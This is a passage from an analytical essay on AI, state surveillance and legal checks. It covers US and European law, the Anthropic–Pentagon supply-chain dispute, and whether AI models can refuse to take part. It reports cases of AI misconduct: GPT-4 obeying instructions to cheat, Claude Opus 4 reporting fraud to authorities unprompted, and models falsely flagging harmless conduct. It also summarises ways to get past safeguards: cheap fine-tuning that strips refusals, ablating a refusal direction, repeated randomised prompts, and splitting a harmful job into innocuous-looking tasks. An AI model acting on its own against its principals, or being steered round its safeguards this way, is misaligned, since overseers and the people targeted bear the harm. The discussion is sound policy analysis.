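The law is less clear about other kinds of data. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as the lawyer Fallon notes.

Whoever controls the system may also have little interest in convicting anyone. The usual remedy for an illegal search is to keep the evidence out of a criminal trial, which doesn't help someone whose licence or visa the state cancels without a trial. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that this remedy generally doesn't apply even in deportation hearings.

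### Data for sale

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government demanded the data. It can also buy data from brokers, who collect it from apps and advertising companies. Courts haven't squarely decided whether such purchases require a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a civil liberties group, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Defense and the tax authority among the agencies that have reportedly bought location data. Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* accuses immigration agents of using purchased data against American citizens who protested, as well as against immigrants.

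The legal article *End-Running Warrants* defends these purchases as constitutional, arguing that an agency buying data on the open market isn't engaged in "state action" in the constitutional sense, so the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. The argument has some merit, since it would be odd if a marketing firm could buy records that a detective couldn't. But a marketing firm can't arrest anyone or put them on a no-fly list. And if agencies may freely buy the data that *Carpenter* forbids them to demand without a warrant, they can avoid the warrant requirement whenever that data is for sale.

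In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* reports that members of both parties have since reintroduced a broader bill. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed warrantless surveillance, told colleagues that the purchases were especially dangerous now that AI could comb through the data. In November 2026, civil society groups were still asking Congress to act.

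### How a law about "relevant" records came to cover everyone

A law can also fail because officials interpret it in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI seek records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The FBI made these requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges normally hear only from the government and work in secret.

In 2006 the government persuaded the court that practically everyone's phone records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find terrorists' calls in it. The court ordered phone companies to supply records to the National Security Agency (NSA) every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, the case about one robbery suspect, to argue that collecting them was constitutional.

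Analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about a phone number before they could search for it, and in 2012 they searched for fewer than 300. But they could then look at the number's contacts, those people's contacts, and their contacts in turn. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000 numbers.

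Hardly anyone outside the government knew about this reading of the law, so hardly anyone could object to it. The court did not fully explain it in writing until August 2013. In March of that year, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

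Secrecy also kept people out of court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't show that the government was watching them. That June, newspapers published a court order that Snowden had leaked, addressed to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November and left the records with the phone companies. The watchdog had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

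Judges and legislators ended the programme, but only after it had run for nine years and an insider, Edward Snowden, had broken the law to reveal it. Before the leak, the secret court had repeatedly approved the collection, and the intelligence committees had known about it. If AI replaces most of the analysts, fewer people will be in a position to expose such a programme.

### A law that lapsed while the collection continued

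Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without a warrant for each person. If one of these foreigners writes to an American, the agencies collect that exchange too. The FBI can later search the collection for the American's name without asking a judge.

The government credits Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks and detect Chinese hackers, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). The FBI has also abused it. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the Substack writer Locke Step, cites a 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for protesters and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The FBI has since tightened its rules. Its searches for Americans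 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

In June 2026 Congress let Section 702, a surveillance law, expire. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Pulte was a housing official and a Trump loyalist. Congress withheld a surveillance power partly because many members distrusted the person who would control it, which is how a formal check should work.

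The collection continued after the law lapsed because the secret court had approved another year of it in March, and the law allows each approval to run its full term, in this case until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who now oversees the agencies, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of messages they collected. In early December 2026, Congress was still arguing over whether to restore the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Wyden told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

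A warrant requirement would make officials explain their searches. Locke Step points out that a warrant application is a sworn document, which an inspector can later check line by line, whereas a search leaves only a log entry. But a warrant rule for searches about particular Americans might not cover analysis by a language model. The statute defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve stored communications. If an agency had a model read the whole collection for signs of hostility to the government, the model might examine millions of Americans' messages without anyone entering a name. It isn't clear whether that would count as one query, millions or none.

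### What Europe forbids in advance

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Three of these bans cover much of what a controller might want to do.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or character, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, with consequences that fit it |
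| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping a person assess a suspect on the basis of verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Identifying passers-by as they appear on camera | Looking for missing people and certain victims, preventing attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

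Police who use one of the exceptions for live identification need a national law that permits it and, normally, advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Act doesn't ban searches of recorded footage but treats them as a high-risk use with separate rules.

A European police force that built a platform like Xinjiang's, which flagged people for using too much electricity, would probably break the EU AI Act's bans on social scoring and crime prediction. But the Act does not cover AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The most likely user of such a platform would be a security service looking for disloyal citizens, and its government would describe the work as national security. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption a little, because the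 Act applies again if the ordinary police start using the same system.

Hungary tested the AI Act's bans within weeks of their taking effect. In March 2025 its parliament let the authorities ban Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups said this broke the Act, while the government could argue that comparing photographs afterwards wasn't live identification. In June more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't punish them. The size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers more than European law did.

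European data-protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A state can avoid this by passing a law that permits the automated decision and includes safeguards, and a similar rule applies to police forces. A state might also try to avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that the agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, an official who spends 20 seconds on a name wouldn't necessarily make the decision a human one. To challenge a decision, though, people must first find out that software was involved and then find a court willing to look into it.

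### One right, two governments

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but how this works in practice has differed greatly between countries. In February 2020 a court in The Hague used the Convention to stop SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud. The government accepted the ruling and didn't appeal.

In August 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester whom the authorities were prosecuting. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object". Russian law didn't require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin couldn't prove that they had used it on him. The European Court of Human Rights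 inferred that they had, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so fast.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that using intrusive facial recognition technology against a peaceful protester wasn't necessary in a democratic society. Lawyers can cite this reasoning in the 46 countries that belong to the Council of Europe, but the Council expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia then passed a law against carrying out the Court's later judgments. The Court could still rule on Glukhin's case because the events took place before the expulsion. It awarded him €9,800 in damages, but it couldn't make Russia pay or turn off its cameras.

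### The Fourth Amendment as a guard against authoritarian rule

Tokson wants American judges to use the Fourth Amendment against authoritarian government as well as to protect privacy. He argues that judges should assume police will use any AI system they adopt everywhere and aggressively. This approach has some basis in existing law. In *Chatrie*, the majority quoted an earlier ruling that the amendment was meant "to place obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance".

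His argument also shows why warrants might not be enough. Constant camera surveillance could catch almost everyone speeding or jaywalking at some point. Under current law, that could give the police grounds to arrest nearly anybody. They could then choose people for their politics and charge them with real offences.

Tokson proposes that judges supervise the use of camera networks, but under a looser standard than an individual warrant. Police could review recordings after someone had reported a crime, and only for places or people obviously connected to it. Courts or legislatures might also limit such reviews to serious crimes and forbid the software to report crimes by itself. After the Virginia robbery, for example, police could have looked at footage from around the credit union, but they couldn't have asked the system to watch the neighbourhood for suspicious people.

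Tokson would never let a police robot use deadly force to protect itself, since it is property. If a robot had to use deadly force to protect someone else, a human operator should normally control it. He would also sharply limit a robot's use of lesser force, because the fear or confusion that might excuse an officer wouldn't excuse a robot. American police may pat down suspects for weapons and check the rooms of a house for attackers, in part because officers could get hurt. Tokson wants judges to revise those powers for robots. Civilian boards could decide which crimes AI may police.

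Many judges would be reluctant to accept this. In *Chatrie*, Alito complained that the majority had issued an advisory opinion, because its answer wouldn't change the result of the case. He would presumably object more strongly to a ruling based on how a future government might use its robots. Judges aren't especially good at predicting authoritarian drift, and a legislature can write detailed rules for robots without waiting for someone to sue. But under these rules, a camera that recorded a stabbing at night couldn't alert the police until a person reported it. A hostile police force could also get around the rule for recordings by citing a real burglary near an opposition party's office to justify watching who visited.

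The Fourth Amendment also covers only searches and seizures. If an AI agent finds a pretext to refuse a taxi driver a licence, the driver would probably have to rely on his right to due process, which means fair notice and a chance to answer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that people facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Such AI might help the driver find the weaknesses in a well-written refusal, provided an independent body heard his appeal.

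### Who carries out a court's order?

All of these remedies assume that the government obeys judges. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and needs the executive's help to enforce its judgments. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president.

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school that was desegregating under a federal court order. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in about 1,000 paratroopers. The Guard then helped protect the students it had been keeping out, because its new commander supported the same court order.

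Governments usually obey courts without any show of force. In a 2018 study of American federal agencies that disobeyed courts, the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo found that judges hardly ever managed to fine an agency or jail an official, because higher courts tended to stop them. But officials still feared a finding of contempt, largely because it shamed them among colleagues and lawyers who thought governments should obey courts. This gives judges a check that, like the refusal check, depends on many people not wanting to take part in something illegal.

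Suppose a judge lifts a travel ban on 5,000 people, and the ruler ignores her ruling. If border officers enforce the ban, each traveller can show an officer the court order, and some officers will let people through or ask their superiors awkward questions. Automatic gates remove this check on the ruler because travellers have nobody to show the order to.

Judges also need officials to tell them the truth. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a government lawyer, told a federal judge that the United States had mistakenly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. The Department of Justice suspended Reuveni and then dismissed him. An AI system's logs might be more complete than an official's memory, but the judge would depend on whoever controls the system to hand over the real logs.

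Automation can also make it easier for a government to comply with court rulings. Australia could reduce its unlawful Robodebt claims to zero across the country without persuading hundreds of local offices to reopen their files. By contrast, after the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials in many Southern states delayed desegregation for years. Machines would remove this kind of obstruction, but only if whoever controlled them wanted to obey the court.

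If a ruler defied a court, it could still order banks to freeze his officials' money or marshals to arrest them. The banks and marshals would have to be willing to obey, and the marshals would have to get past any machines the ruler used as guards. It therefore matters a good deal which jobs a state automates first. Judges lose much less power if the state automates only its border gates than if it also replaces the officers who could arrest the minister in charge of them.

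Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation. Perhaps judges or a legal panel would hold an "off switch", or developers would train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. But the executive would have physical control of the weapons, and its engineers could disconnect the switch or replace the software. A system that shut down unless a judge renewed its permission every month would be harder to defeat, because the engineers would have to get it running again before the ruler could use it. Armies would have good reason to reject this for weapons they need in a war, because an enemy could disarm them by attacking the court. Amodei also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which avoids that problem, though a ruler could break the ban with weapons bought for use abroad.

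| Restraint | When it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't store the data, or can't decrypt it | Before the state has the data | Companies keeping that design |
| A ban on buying or combining data | Before the state has the data | Agencies obeying while they still lack the data |
| No public money for cameras or robots | Before the system exists | The legislature's control of spending |
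| A warrant for data that a company holds | At each request | The company refusing without one |
| A warrant to search the state's own data | At each search | Officials asking for it and keeping honest logs |
| Excluding illegal evidence | After the search | The state choosing to prosecute |
| An order to stop or pay damages | After the harm | The executive carrying it out |

Early restraints are more robust because a ruler can't misuse data or robots he doesn't have. Google's decision to move location records onto people's phones would protect those people even from a government that ignored *Chatrie*. But legislators have to agree on such measures while the abuse is still hypothetical and the benefits of surveillance, such as catching a robber, are easy to see. Congress has known for years that agencies buy location data, and it hasn't managed to stop them.

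A later government can also repeal an early ban. But it would then have to buy equipment, connect databases and hire people to do this work, which takes time and is hard to hide. Russia's draft register took about three years to go from law to regular enforcement. In a country with working courts and elections, opponents could use that time to stop such a system while people still did the enforcing.

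## Can AI companies, or AI models themselves, refuse to take part?

A government that wants an AI model to read its citizens' messages usually has to get the model from a company, which can set conditions or refuse to sell. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, so a model may refuse even after the company has sold it. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested both kinds of refusal.

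### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The terms allowed the model to be used for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people with no human involved. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million while both prohibitions were in force.

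In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, said on a Hoover Institution (2026) podcast that much of national security law doesn't treat it as surveillance when an agency buys location data and combines it with other purchased data. A contract for all lawful uses could therefore have allowed much of what most people call mass surveillance.

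Amodei gave the Pentagon a different reason for each exception. He wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Better models may weaken the objection about weapons, but they strengthen the one about surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage American systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile,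 since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that ban, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a company that used Claude only to answer customers' questions could not have remained a defence contractor.

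Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The case against a supplier's veto

Michael reasoned that Anthropic wanted to constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He said the company had offered to consider exceptions if officials telephoned to ask, which would have given it a part in operational decisions. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the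 Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere.

A commander has reason to worry about refusals. Suppose a model is tracking vehicles for soldiers under fire, and the model or its maker decides that the work has become forbidden surveillance. The soldiers can't wait while lawyers discuss the definition. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

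Dwarkesh Patel, who supports Anthropic's stand, accepts much of this. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk decides Congress hasn't authorised a war. No defence secretary could depend on a service on those terms, and Patel says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's deal in Hegseth's place.

That is a good argument for buying from another company, and Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. It doesn't justify trying to stop thousands of other companies from trading with Anthropic. The appeal to elected officials is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for war. Voters can remove a president more easily than the head of a company, but removing a president may become harder once he can watch everyone who organises against him.

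### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The law in her case concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no reasonable basis for treating Anthropic as one.

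In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described the limits on Claude Gov as "purely contractual". Once the Pentagon had the model, Anthropic couldn't see officials' prompts, change the model or switch it off. If the Pentagon had exceeded those limits, the company might never have found out.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during an armed conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

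The majority's reasoning bears directly on whether models can refuse. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. According to RedState, Judge Gregory Katsas didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the company manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain uses, which made the risk a "certainty". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might supply new versions.

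Some of the evidence was weak. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent.

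Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that no company could keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

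If the September ruling stands, American AI companies can still refuse to take part, but a company that trains its model to refuse could lose its own defence work and its role in other contractors' defence work.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government punishing Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and published part of the contract, which mostly listed laws the Pentagon already had to obey. Many users and some OpenAI employees objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and in early March OpenAI published stronger wording.

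| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters and staff with security clearances |

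Critics focused on the qualifications, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called "weasel words". An agency that targets foreigners and collects Americans' messages along the way can say it didn't collect them intentionally, much as Clapper told Congress that the NSA wasn't "wittingly" collecting data on millions of people. And if "consistent with applicable laws" limits the promise, the promise may forbid little that wasn't already illegal. The rule on weapons also depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

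Some of this criticism is too harsh. Under the new wording, the ban includes tracking Americans with commercially bought data, the gap that Ball described and Congress has failed to close. OpenAI also said it would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safety filters, so its staff might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic couldn't have seen. OpenAI made a weaker promise but may have kept more power to enforce it. Outsiders can't tell which matters more without the full contract.

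Under the Washington court's reasoning, OpenAI's filters might also count as manipulation if they blocked something the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon hasn't designated OpenAI a risk, so whether a company is designated one depends largely on whether the government is angry with it.

### Someone else will sell it

A government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose six companies can provide a good enough model and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all six refuse is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so the government would probably find a supplier even though each company is likely to refuse.

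Earlier refusals fit this pattern. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data and was planning to use Amazon's cloud instead.

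A government without a willing company could also use an open-weight model. Patel thinks the best models of early 2027 may be capable of enabling mass surveillance once someone removes their safeguards, and that open-weight models will catch up with them by late 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That figure comes from benchmarks, which some developers may train their models to do well on, so the lag in practical work could be longer. Many of the best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which an American security agency would be reluctant to trust.

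Open-weight models can already replace a company's model for simpler work such as watching cameras, and Patel based his cost estimate on them. A company's refusal limits a state more when it needs an agent to pursue a complicated case for months, but only until open-weight models can do that too.

Open-weight models have had some training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can undo it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain a version of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse hardly any harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in each of 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal calculations, and that suppressing this pattern made the models comply.

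A company can still make surveillance slower and more expensive by refusing to take part. An agency that runs its own model needs chips, engineers and secure buildings, and cloud companies could refuse to supply some of these. A refusal can also reveal what a government wants to do. Bulk collection of phone records lasted for years partly because the phone companies complied in silence, but the public learned within weeks that the Pentagon wouldn't accept a separate ban on mass surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their rival Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The public argument also seems to have helped improve OpenAI's wording.

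The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court, joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) along with the Cato Institute. But it also argued in March 2026 that people's privacy shouldn't depend on negotiations between a few powerful executives and officials, and that Congress should write the limits into law. A company can change its terms when it needs money, and the next chief executive may not share Amodei's views. A statute would also bind an agency that used an open-weight model. Until Congress passes one, a contract is sometimes the only limit on lawful bulk analysis.

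### Models that obey the law

A developer can build limits on use into the model instead of writing them into the contract. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws, such as criminal laws and those that protect constitutional rights. They call an agent that would do anything for its boss an "AI henchman". The threat of prison can deter a human henchman but not software, and the law often shields the officials who give the orders.

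Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code, which is unworkable for a phrase such as "unreasonable search". O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models make this unnecessary because they can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. In their proposal, an agent would check whether an instruction was legal and refuse it if it wasn't. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, which wouldn't require giving them rights.

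Law-following AI restrains only rulers who break the law, which excludes many of the rulers people fear most. Suppose a controller wants to stop a taxi driver from organising a strike by finding a pretext to refuse him a licence. In a country that protects strikers, a law-following agent should refuse to help. In Russia, the same agent would apply the exit ban to a man who ignored his summons, because Russian law requires it. In the United States, it would probably analyse location data that an agency had bought.

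An AI agent also has to decide whose reading of the law to accept. An agent working for the NSA in 2006 would have found a court order authorising the bulk collection of phone records and would reasonably have complied, but in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed the programme. An agent that relied on its own reading might have refused, but few people would want government AI agents to override every court ruling they disagreed with. A sensible compromise might be to follow rulings from courts that hear both sides and be much more suspicious of secret rulings, though a ruler would still control which documents the agent saw.

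### Rules that go beyond the law

Some developers' published rules cover abuses that may be legal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a long description of how it wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Anthropic's reasoning is that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, so those people could act as a check by refusing. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse too.

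In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy. A model will often lack the facts to answer these questions. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general models. The company says some specialised models don't fully fit it, and outsiders don't know how much of it applies to Claude Gov.

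Since 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. Neither company's rules bind a government that uses another developer's model.

### What models do when someone asks

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Nils Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and AI models obeyed dishonest instructions. In one task, a human or AI agent reported die rolls for someone who earned more for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents fully complied, while GPT-4 did so more than nine times in ten. Other models also complied more often than people did. Lying about dice is trivial compared with persecuting someone, and newer models may behave differently, but the result supports the fear that fewer orders would be refused if machines replaced people.

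Models refuse some political requests. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Both the company and its model refused. The user later returned with a progress report to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other documents from the user mentioned Chinese models running on local computers.

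A user can also hide the purpose of a request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company and broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Surveillance would be even easier to disguise. A controller could get a list of disloyal people by asking one copy of a model to summarise each person's messages, another to score from 1 to 10 how strongly each summary criticises public services, and a third to sort the scores. A company that monitors hotel reviews might make almost the same requests.

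Repeated attempts can also get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues tried random variations of harmful requests, such as changes in spelling and capital letters. With 10,000 attempts per request, they got GPT-4o to comply with 89 percent of the requests. Developers have since improved their defences, but a controller with his own copy of a model can test an instruction thousands of times in private, find a wording that works, and then use it on the whole population. A general who rehearses an illegal order with his troops, by contrast, risks a leak or a mutiny.

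A model that reliably refused would be a stronger check on a ruler than people are. Its copies would probably all refuse the same order, and the ruler couldn't bribe or frighten them. He would have to retrain the model or find another, but for now both are fairly easy for a government that has the model's parameters and competent engineers.

### Whose conscience?

If developers do learn to build models that can't be talked out of their values, Patel thinks this might sometimes save lives. Patel's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose equipment reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged the warning false. A perfectly obedient machine might have passed it on as genuine.

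But Patel also says that one person's virtue is another person's misalignment. A model that always obeys its controller removes the check that refusal could provide, while one that refuses according to its own values gives power to whoever chose those values. In China, rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese models commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square. A Chinese model that declines to help a dissident is also refusing on principle, following values set by the party.

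In the United States, a few employees at a private company can make that choice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed at once because Grok was posting in public, but a similar change in a police system could go unnoticed for a long time.

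Amodei has suggested that companies give their models different constitutions and let users choose. This would stop one company from imposing its morality on everybody, but it wouldn't restrain a government, because a government that wanted to watch its opponents would choose the model least likely to refuse.

The dilemma is milder if a model may refuse but not resist. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may openly decline to help, as a conscientious objector, but should not lie, sabotage the work or prevent its own retraining. Tests show why this restraint is needed. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 evidence of fraud in a simulated drug trial, access to email and an instruction to act boldly, and the model reported the fraud to the authorities on its own initiative. In later tests some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct as wrongdoing, such as a sweet manufacturer putting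 sugar in its sweets. If a model misjudges a situation, declining to help causes a delay, while locking officials out of their own system could cause a disaster.

A model that refuses orders without resisting retraining is safer than one that resists, but easier to replace. If it refuses to select protesters for arrest, a determined controller may have a compliant version within days. The refusal protects citizens only if someone else learns of it and can act before the model is replaced, or if the controller can't retrain it alone.

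### Keeping control out of one person's hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that would make it much harder to retrain a model to serve one person. Developers and governments would agree on rules against models helping with coups, and would include them in the models' training and in contracts for government use. The rules would apply to the head of the company and the head of state as well as to ordinary users. Independent auditors would inspect models for secret loyalties, and strong security would prevent tampering after the inspection.

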